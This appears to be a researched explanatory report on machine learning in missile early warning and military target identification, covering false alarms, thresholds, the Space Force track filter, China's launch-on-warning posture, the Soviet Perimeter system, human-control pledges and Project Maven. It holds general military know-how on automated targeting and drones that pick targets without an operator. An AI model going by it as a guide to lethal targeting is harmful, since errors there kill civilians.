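# AI Pattern Recognition in Early Warning and Target Identification: Why States Want It and How It Can Fail

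## How machines recognise attacks and targets

Early warning is the detection of an attack, above all a missile launch, soon enough to respond before it lands. Target identification is deciding that a detected object, place or person is a particular kind of military target. Both depend on sensors such as infrared satellites, radars and drone cameras, which collect more data than analysts can review, so armed forces want computers to do part of the work. Increasingly, the software uses machine learning, which means it learns from examples how to sort data, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers.

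Early warning and target identification both turn an uncertain signal into a decision about using force, and both can go wrong in the same two ways. The system can report an attack or target that isn't there, which is a false positive (usually called a false alarm in early warning), or it can miss a real one, which is a false negative. A false positive in drone video can kill a family in a car, while a false alarm of nuclear attack could, at worst, start a nuclear war.

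### From a launch to the President

The American warning system is the best documented. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) also includes the people who run those systems in NC3.

A ballistic missile is easiest to find in its first minutes, while its engines burn. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, puts this boost phase at four to seven minutes for a Russian missile. Space-Based Infrared System satellites detect the heat of the exhaust. Some of their sensors sweep the Earth continuously and others stay fixed on regions crews select, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021).

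Heat alone is weak evidence of a launch, since sunlight and aurora can look similar in infrared. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the three stages that follow from a 2011 instruction by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces and may since have replaced the instruction. Detection means picking out a launch from glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's direction and location to work out whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Before any of these judgements, software has to join successive heat readings into a track, a series of positions that seem to belong to one object.

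Machine learning can screen missile tracks before they reach an operator. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes a filter that the Space Force planned to bring into service by early 2025. Space Force staff were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The filter assesses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and is meant to remove the false ones. A trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that it could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Sodders does not say how many real launches the trial included, and if there were only a few, the result is weak evidence that the filter will not discard a real one.

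The ratio of 1,200 to one describes the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. The squadron commander told C4ISRNET that his crews had detected about 1,000 missiles in 2020. At 6,500 tracks a month, that would mean fewer than a hundred false tracks for each real one, which is hard to reconcile with 1,200 to one. Perhaps the two offices count events differently. By either figure, nearly everything that looks like a missile at first is something else.

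The detections that remain after sorting go to a crew of about half a dozen people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes crews at work on the night of 13 April 2024, when Iran launched some 300 missiles and drones at Israel. A chime sounds, an operator checks the trajectory and the track's developing profile, a second experienced operator confirms it, and the crew notifies an operations centre that alerts anyone in the path. The speed of this process depends on people as well as software. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that when Iran attacked again that October, a crew led by an officer who had worked during the April attack cut processing times by more than 38 per cent.

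For an attack on North America, the warning system applies dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must both confirm an attack. Satellites detect the missile first, and ground radars pick it up later, in the middle of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the system that merges the satellite and radar data into an assessment for the President. This is sensor fusion, which means combining data from several sensors into one track or verdict. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* reports that the Space Force is replacing the ground software that does some of this work because the old version cannot process the volume of data from new satellites. Space Operations Command accepted the new data processing for one squadron's operations in September 2025. Sodders mentions no machine learning in it, and new warning software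 need not be AI.

The last step is the report to leaders. In 1980 an alarm could go through three successive telephone conferences, and only the third, the missile attack conference, included the President. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Global Zero estimates that warning teams must now declare no, medium or high confidence in the warning four minutes after launch, and that the President's briefing starts around the ninth minute. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces, the President would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, after subtracting the time needed to carry out a launch.

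The time pressure comes from the option to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it arrives. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack.

### From a vehicle on video to a strike

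Suppose a drone circling over a road films a truck that may be carrying rockets. The first program to process the video is a classifier, which assigns an input, such as an image or a radar track, to a category, usually with a score. It draws a box round anything in each frame that resembles one of its categories and adds a label and score, such as "truck, 0.87". A second program links the boxes from frame to frame so that the truck keeps one identity when it passes behind a building, though it can confuse the truck with a different one. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with this kind of video.

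Before labelling a truck a target, analysts compare footage of it with other images, intercepted calls and informants' reports to settle whose it is and what it is doing. Machine learning can help to find this related material. An infrared sensor records a rocket plume directly, but whether a truck is a military target depends on its use and its owner, which no camera records, so the label is partly a judgement.

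Then somebody has to approve the strike. In a typical Western procedure, a commander, usually with a lawyer available, weighs the identification, the likely harm to civilians and the choice of weapon. The truck may have been put on the commander's list by a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) outlines such a tool for nuclear targeting. It would rank targets by threat, strategic importance and position, and re-rank them as intelligence arrives, with targeting officers approving the changes. After approval, a crew fires. On some drones, image recognition also keeps the weapon on its target in the final seconds, when jamming may have cut the operator's link. Analysts then assess the damage, often from the same kind of video. Nuclear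 planners follow a comparable sequence from target development to damage assessment, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* presents as deliberate and methodical.

### Training, scores and thresholds

To build a classifier that finds rocket launchers, engineers collect thousands of images, and people label each one as a launcher, lorry or bus. The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers and uses them to compute a score for every label on every image. A training algorithm measures how far the scores are from the right answers and adjusts the numbers slightly, so that the correct label scores higher next time. After many rounds, the program gets most of the training images right. The engineers then test it on labelled images they kept aside, because a program can do well on its training images by memorising them.

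A score of 0.9 for "launcher" means a 90 per cent chance only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten objects with that score are launchers, and only while conditions and the base rate (the share of launchers among the objects scored) stay as they were in the check. If the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Otherwise the score measures how closely the object resembles the training images. A simple classifier with three labels will assign one of them even to an object that fits none, such as a fairground ride, sometimes with a high score.

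Somebody must also choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass the camera, 100 of them launchers. With invented but realistic figures, the choice looks like this:

| Alarm threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 180 |

Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier or sensor can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do. The sensible setting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

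Warning officers have faced this trade-off for decades. Hart and Goldwater called it "a continuing problem" to keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping the system with irrelevant detections. According to the passages Hayes quotes from Strategic Command's instruction, the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero. The instruction puts speed first and accepts more false reports when warning troops within range of short-range missiles, but requires "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America. The difference makes sense because a soldier who gets a false alarm only makes a needless run to a bunker. When Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at bases in Iraq in January 2020, they were in the air for about six minutes, and the warning gave the remaining troops time to take cover. Nobody died, though more than a hundred people later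 needed treatment for brain injuries.

Machines can recognise attacks and targets without machine learning. The satellite system of 1980 compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and warning systems still raise alerts when a reading passes a preset limit. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call this older approach rules-based, because people write an "if this, then that" rule for each condition they can foresee. An engineer can read these rules to see why the alarm went off, but they fail when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for. Machine learning usually covers many more conditions, including some that nobody could put into words, but it is hard to find out why it produced a particular result, and it fails on inputs unlike its training data.

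A model can fail when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Snow, a new camouflage pattern or a new type of missile can cause it. Nuclear warning is especially vulnerable. Hruby and Miller point out that data on failures of warning systems are scarce, and that real data on ballistic missile launches exist but may need simulated additions for newer missiles. Those simulations include only the conditions their makers thought to add.

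### What the software does, and what it leaves to people

Finding a launcher in an image is object recognition, and a person can check the answer by looking at the same image. Pattern-of-life analysis infers what a person or building is from weeks of movements, phone contacts or visits to an address. There is no single picture to check, and the system may classify a courier and a baker with the same round alike. Sensor fusion can use one sensor's data to catch another's mistake if the two don't share a weakness, but it can also attach a correct radar track to the wrong object. Language models, which generate text, can summarise intelligence reports for an officer. They typically err by omitting a doubt that was in the original or adding a detail that wasn't, and their summaries usually come with no score that could be used to set a threshold.

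The role a force gives the software matters as much as the technique. Software may advise a person, for example by ranking targets for a commander who can still examine the evidence. The danger in this role is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hruby and Miller also describe the opposite fault, a "trust gap", in which people ignore correct output.

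Software may instead filter what a person sees. The Space Force's false-track filter does this, and so does a program that searches hours of drone video and passes on a few clips. Operators can reject a false positive that gets through, but they cannot recover a real launch that the filter has removed, because it never reaches the screen. Filtering can therefore affect false negatives more than any other role short of full automation, though people often describe it as a modest clerical aid.

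Software may also act without a person, as some ships' guns do when they are set to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Hruby and Miller consider automated nuclear retaliatory launch as a case of this and conclude that states should avoid it. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy since 2022 has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions. This plainly rules out software that launches nuclear weapons on its own. It may also limit software that filters tracks, since removing one is arguably an action critical to informing the President.

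### Evidence and secrecy

Official documents and military writings often show what armed forces want from these systems, but much less often how well the systems work. Probability theory can be used to calculate the consequences of a given error rate, but the rate itself has to be measured, and software tests measure it only for the images tested. Experiments on operators measure how people treat a machine's advice when no lives depend on it. Cold War records describe real alarms, but from older machines. Strike records and investigations of single strikes come from actual wars, but it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from the software, the intelligence behind it or the officer who approved the strike. There is far less evidence on nuclear uses than on conventional ones, because warning crews have detected thousands of missile launches but never a nuclear attack.

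Secrecy limits the public evidence on both warning and targeting. The Space Force refused to tell C4ISRNET how long its crews took to send the warning in January 2020, saying that exact timings would help an enemy. Strategic Command blacked out its ten measures of warning performance before releasing the instruction that Hayes analysed, and the rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, as Hays notes. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred parts of their account from public hints. In targeting, outsiders can often establish which building a bomb hit and who died there without learning whether a classifier helped choose the target.

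## Why states want AI in missile warning: official documents and military writings

Warning crews have far more missiles to watch than they had a few years ago. Whiting (2026) told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* that his command's sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025. The squadron commander who spoke to C4ISRNET said his crews' total for 2020 was about 1,000. The counts may differ in scope, since Whiting's covers every sensor under his command, but recent wars make a steep rise easy to believe. Iran alone fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in mass salvos during its twelve-day war with Israel in 2025.

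### Too much data and too few minutes

A salvo is harder to process than the same number of launches spread over a month because heat readings from missiles rising side by side lie close together, and software can assign a reading to the wrong missile's track. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to address this problem with AI. According to the call for bids, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of enemy weapons current.

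DIU wants one program to fuse live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and to show the result within five seconds of receiving the data, ideally within two. Each alert must carry a confidence score and a record of which data it came from. The alerts should work whether an analyst checks each one, a person supervises the process, or the whole process runs automatically. DIU gives figures for speed and volume but sets no maximum rate of false alarms. A proven record of better accuracy would help a bidder but is not required.

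The normal data rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly that of one high-definition video, is surprisingly low for what DIU calls "massive streams", although the program must also handle bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute. Presumably other systems will have filtered the raw data first.

The people who would use such a tool are mostly fighting conventional wars. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) links the project to overworked operators and a chronic shortage of interceptors such as the Patriot. A crew with few interceptors has to decide within minutes which incoming missiles to intercept.

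Nuclear warning is also short of time, and several writers hope AI will provide more. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that a model that recognises patterns faster than people do could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The gain for a president is probably modest. By Global Zero's estimate, warning teams already have to give their verdict four minutes after launch, and software cannot shorten the part of that time that passes before the missile's course is clear. If AI saved a full minute of checking, and all of it went to a president with less than ten minutes to decide, the president would gain a little over a tenth. The same minute would be worth much more to soldiers under a missile with a six-minute flight.

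Military officials tend to want to use the time gained to act faster. In September 2025, the Space Force accepted satellite data processing for a ground system called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Space Systems Command, the branch of the Space Force that buys its equipment, announced better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. One of its colonels, Stevie Medeiros, called quick use of the infrared data critical to "decision dominance". FORGE is good evidence that the Space Force wants speed and capacity, but not that it wants machine learning, which the announcement does not mention. The system's open design makes it easier to add other companies' software later, some of which could use machine learning.

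In a separate account of Space Systems Command's AI strategy, the command's data and AI officer, Bartley Stewart, says the aim is faster and more accurate decisions. In missile warning these two aims can conflict, because an operator who waits for a radar to confirm a satellite's report makes a more accurate decision but makes it minutes later.

### False alarms and broken sensors

The most concrete project for reducing false alarms is the Space Force filter that removes false missile tracks before an operator sees them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes what appears to be the same software, which the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024. Nearly every initial track is false, so a crew that spends less time on sunlight and aurora has more time for the other tracks.

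Agahi also suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. American satellites already did a version of this in 1980, but a trained model might match a launch through cloud or from an unusual angle, where a fixed comparison would fail.

Her more novel proposal is to use the software to monitor the sensors themselves. A program would learn a satellite or radar's normal readings and alert operators to changes that suggest a fault. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so the benefit could be large. This use also avoids the worst shortage of data in nuclear warning, because sensors constantly produce normal readings and break down often enough for engineers to collect examples. But a new weapon or enemy interference can also cause strange readings, and an operator who has just read "probable sensor fault" may dismiss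 them.

Agahi doubts that better detection would tell leaders what they care about, which is whether a launch is a threat. Software may establish that a missile has taken off, but the answer to that question depends on politics and on what else is happening that day, which the sensors do not record. She adds that more information does not necessarily produce better decisions.

### Missiles that are harder to follow

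A ballistic missile coasts after its engines stop, so older warning systems could predict its point of impact by extending its arc. Newer weapons are less predictable. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, drops back into the upper atmosphere and steers from there, low enough to stay below a distant radar's horizon for much of the flight. A fractional orbital bombardment system sends its warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit, so it can approach from the south when most of the radars face north. Whiting told the Senate that China was developing both and that they could approach from any direction to evade American warning radars. Cruise missiles have always been hard to track because they fly low and give off little heat.

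Whiting used these weapons to argue for Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Pentagon slides shown to companies that August gave AI a central role in the plans, including connecting existing sensors and interceptors and speeding up detection and tracking, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Officials have since written in Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* that the country's defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to deal with fast, manoeuvring missiles. The announcement concerns interceptors in orbit, for which the command has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion and promised a first demonstration in 2028.

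These weapons are a stronger reason to build more satellites than to adopt AI. If a radar cannot detect a glider because it is below the horizon, better software will not find it in the radar's data. AI would be more useful for combining the faint, scattered detections that a large fleet of tracking satellites would produce from many angles. Orbiting interceptors also create pressure to automate. To hit a missile while its engines are still burning, an interceptor has to be fired within a few minutes of the missile's launch, which makes it tempting to let software decide whether a heat source is a missile. A mistaken shot would waste an interceptor or destroy a space rocket. The same satellites and some of the same processing also supply the warning that goes to the President.

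### How much of this is nuclear policy

US Strategic Command has become more enthusiastic about AI. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, collected the command's statements for a speech in July. The association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of the command claimed in October 2024 that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and strengthens deterrence. In March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to interpret vast streams of data. Kimball objects that the faster pace may leave people too little time to oversee decisions and the plans behind them.

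Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts who follow the Pentagon closely, see less urgency. In June they wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

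Both accounts can be true. Strategic Command has a large staff that plans, schedules and writes reports, and its "data streams" may have nothing to do with incoming missiles. Scharre and Depp are probably right about the Pentagon's priorities. That is limited reassurance about missile warning, because the satellites that detect short-range missiles in the Middle East would also detect an attack on the United States. DIU does not mention nuclear weapons in its call for bids, but a tool that worked well in Gulf air defence could still end up in the nuclear warning system, even if no one had made nuclear AI a priority.

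### China and the fear of losing its missiles

A state with a small nuclear force has a further reason to want fast warning. If an enemy could destroy most of the state's missiles on the ground, too few might be left to retaliate, making its threat to retaliate less credible. The state can hide its missiles, build more of them, or prepare to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power concluded that China now has infrared satellites and large radars to support this last option, called "early warning counterstrike" in the report and known in the United States as launch on warning.

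*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an April 2026 study by Richter and Tom in the journal *China Brief*, traces the motive through Chinese texts. The government's 2015 white paper on military strategy prioritized early warning and rapid response to help nuclear forces survive. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as requirements, and contains very little on false alarms. Richter and Tom also report public praise for a director at the Rocket Force's equipment academy who had removed security measures because they slowed command and control.

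Chinese engineers want to meet the demand for speed partly through sensor fusion. In several papers, researchers affiliated with the Chinese military use machine learning to combine different sensors' measurements of a missile into a single assessment. One group, at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, sought to make recognition faster and more automatic. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time, as American writers also hope. China has the data problem too. In 2024, a Chinese aviation commentator conceded that human analysts could not keep up with the satellite images needed to track stealth aircraft.

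Richter and Tom conclude from this that an officer who receives only a combined score may find it hard to tell whether two sensors agreed or one dominated the result, and that people may trust the score when they have only minutes left. They judge that China "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards" and prefers technical fixes for false alarms to rules that would slow its response.

Their evidence supports the technical part of that claim better than the part about safeguards. Richter and Tom write that it is difficult to know with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree, and that China could fuse data and still have such a rule. They list signs that would point to one: fused results that serve only as advice, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among leaders. They find few of these in Chinese publications. But the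 absence of a published safeguard is weak evidence that none exists, because a government is very unlikely to print its rules for authorising nuclear use in an engineering journal, and the United States keeps its own certification rules secret.

An older finding is open to similar doubt. In a 2018 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lora Saalman reported on 904 Chinese technical writings about AI. Richter and Tom summarise the result as showing that the Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, whereas American military analysts worried more about false positives. That fits a country afraid of missing the attack that destroys its missiles. It may also reflect the writers' jobs, since an engineer who designs radars to find stealth aircraft will write about missed aircraft whatever the nuclear policy is. The survey is also eight years old, and China has built much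 of its warning system since then.

Chinese specialists study false alarms. Researchers connected with the Air Force Early Warning Academy published a study in 2019 of the natural sources of false alarms in infrared satellites, and in 2020 they reviewed ways to suppress these alarms. In 2021 three other Chinese researchers proposed a method that predicts where a real object should appear next and combines several scans of that small area, since a moving missile will appear there repeatedly and random noise seldom will. An expert writing that year in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces makes false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom read this as a veiled criticism of China's policy.

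### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leaders

Soviet planners worried about decapitation, an attack that would kill the people authorized to order retaliation or cut them off from their forces. The danger seemed acute in the early 1980s, when the United States was about to put missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow in well under fifteen minutes. The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, which went into service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand.

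After the Cold War, retired Soviet officers described how Perimeter worked, including Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation. Other equipment would check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. By Yarynich's account, Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and rejected it.

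Perimeter used fixed conditions, and nothing in these accounts suggests machine learning. It is relevant to AI because it addressed the pressure on leaders to fire on an uncertain warning. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire early and can wait. Perimeter's sensors also had an easier task than a warning satellite, since a nearby nuclear explosion is much harder to mistake for something else than a point of heat on another continent. The drawback was that the system could have started a nuclear strike when every senior leader was dead or out of contact. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

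### Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan

No public document from these five governments appears to make a case for machine learning in missile warning. Russia comes closest to giving a motive. Its published principles on nuclear deterrence, revised in 2024, list reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This gives Russia an obvious interest in reliable warning, but the principles do not mention AI as a way to get it.

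Britain and France have less need to hurry because each keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea and can retaliate after the first explosions. Britain operates a large warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire as part of the American network, so American choices about software may affect what British officers see. India and Pakistan are close enough for some missiles to arrive within minutes, so they have strong reasons to want quick warning but very little time to use it. Neither has announced a working network of missile-warning satellites, and accounts of their plans for AI in nuclear warning are mostly inferred from geography.

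### What the promises of human control cover

Governments have been more willing to say what AI will not do. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a step, call it valuable but only a beginning. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, traces the idea of human control to the hope that a sceptical officer will doubt the computer, as one did in the Soviet Union in 1983.

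The statement covers only the decision, not the information that leads to it. A Chinese or American program could discard tracks, combine sensor data and rate an attack as 97 per cent certain, and the president's order would still be a human decision. The American policy of 2022 is wider because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the President's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in using that wording the same year, in a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Even this wording leaves open whether a person who only watches an automatic filter counts as being in the loop.

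In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that a person must act to carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. The act does not set a standard for warning software. In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which covers warning systems as well as launch orders. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

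Diplomacy made little more progress in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed document. In November, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the year and observed that governments find it easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments to renounce them. The centre still expects AI to be among the more promising subjects for nuclear diplomacy, partly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to keep up.

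Proposals for further action would mostly extend the existing promise to more countries. Messmer suggests that all nuclear-armed states adopt the US-China position, jointly or one by one, and discuss how they use AI in their military systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards. In missile warning, such a safeguard might require that officers always see each sensor's own report beside the combined result. DIU's demand for a record of where data came from shows that a buyer can write a similar requirement into a contract.

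### Intentions and results

Officials write these documents to win budgets, attract bidders or impress an enemy, so they have little reason to publish bad results. An officer at the squadron that uses FORGE credits it with "more accuracy", but Space Systems Command gives no error rate for the old system or the new one. DIU will have companies demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, where the data may look very different from the classified data of a real attack. The best public figure for AI in missile warning still comes from the early trial of the Space Force's false-track filter. No government appears to have published how often AI in its working warning system raises a false alarm or misses a launch.

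## Why states want AI in target identification: official documents and military writings

Armed forces write more openly about AI in targeting than about AI in missile warning, partly because they have already used it for targeting in several wars. Their oldest reason for wanting it is that they collect far more data than they can examine. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Joseph Votel, who ran American operations in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls leaving a lot of information "on the floor" for lack of analysts. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Gregory Allen, a defence analyst, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017 that a team working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of the data from a single drone with wide-area cameras.

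Analysts also get tired. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave this as the original reason for Project Maven in a public demonstration in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get distracted and "miss things". Software that checks every frame should miss fewer launchers than a tired analyst. It will also flag objects that any analyst would have dismissed, a problem Stanley did not discuss. Ukraine's Defence Ministry did not discuss false detections either when it announced in 2024 that its Avengers software was spotting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, a figure that includes any false detections.

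### Moving targets and short target lists

Delay matters most when the target can drive away. A launcher that travels at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 80 square kilometres five minutes after the last sighting. After half an hour the area is about 2,800 square kilometres, or 36 times as large, because it grows with the square of the delay. Roads and hills narrow the search, but cutting half an hour of analysis to five minutes still leaves a much smaller area to cover. To shorten such delays, Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors with weapons by 2027.

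To destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots had to identify them correctly as well as reach them quickly. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the war, coalition aircraft made nearly 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. The survey suggests that pilots who reported kills might have hit decoys or ordinary trucks.

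Israel's problem was instead that its air force could bomb known targets faster than intelligence officers could find new ones. *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, published under the initials Y.S., describes people as the bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. In November 2023, the military said on its website that software called the Gospel was producing targets at a fast pace.

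These figures measure success by the length of the target list. Lowering a classifier's alarm threshold would also lengthen the list, by adding mistaken targets. The Israeli military says analysts check each target independently and denies using AI to predict whether a person is a militant. It describes Lavender, the system at the centre of that dispute, as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists gave a very different account.

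### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals between small drones and their pilots. The link often fails as the drone nears the ground, so engineers add image recognition to keep the drone on target. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 per cent.

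Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives two examples of what drones can do without a communications link. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack a target by itself, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Examining a captured drone can reveal what its computer is able to do, but it is harder to establish how much Russian units let it do by itself.

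Letting a drone choose a tank is a much bigger step than keeping it on one that a pilot has already identified, because the software may have to identify the target after the link has failed, when nobody can correct a mistake. AI is also not the only way to deal with jamming, since both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that autonomous drones from American start-ups proved error-prone in Ukraine and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming.

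### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to label objects in drone video from the war against Islamic State. Its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said the software should recognise 38 kinds of object. American forces in the Middle East were using the first version by the end of the year.

Google supplied some of the image-recognition technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company should not be in the business of war, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The withdrawal did little to slow the project. Other companies continued the work, above all Palantir, which sells software for combining data. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that July the Pentagon hired it and three other companies to develop AI agents.

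Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide Maven among several offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, took over most of the image recognition, while Palantir's Maven Smart System grew into a platform for displaying many kinds of data and planning strikes. Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

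On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Palantir's Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. This status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Palantir says the geospatial agency's part of Maven had held the same status since 2023, so the order applied only to the company's platform.

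By then every American combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to all authorized personnel, as Vincent reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). Most of these users probably never choose a target, because the platform also holds troop records and supply data.

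### From a click to a strike

Stanley began his demonstration with a map that combines many data feeds. He said officers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Recognition software marks objects in the images, and with three mouse clicks a user turns one of them into a "detection" and sends it into a workflow. The platform then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or other weapon could best attack the target. An officer selects a course of action, and the platform sends it on to be carried out. AI tools also exist for estimating civilian harm and assessing strikes afterwards, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Newspapers reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped to rank targets in the war with Iran.

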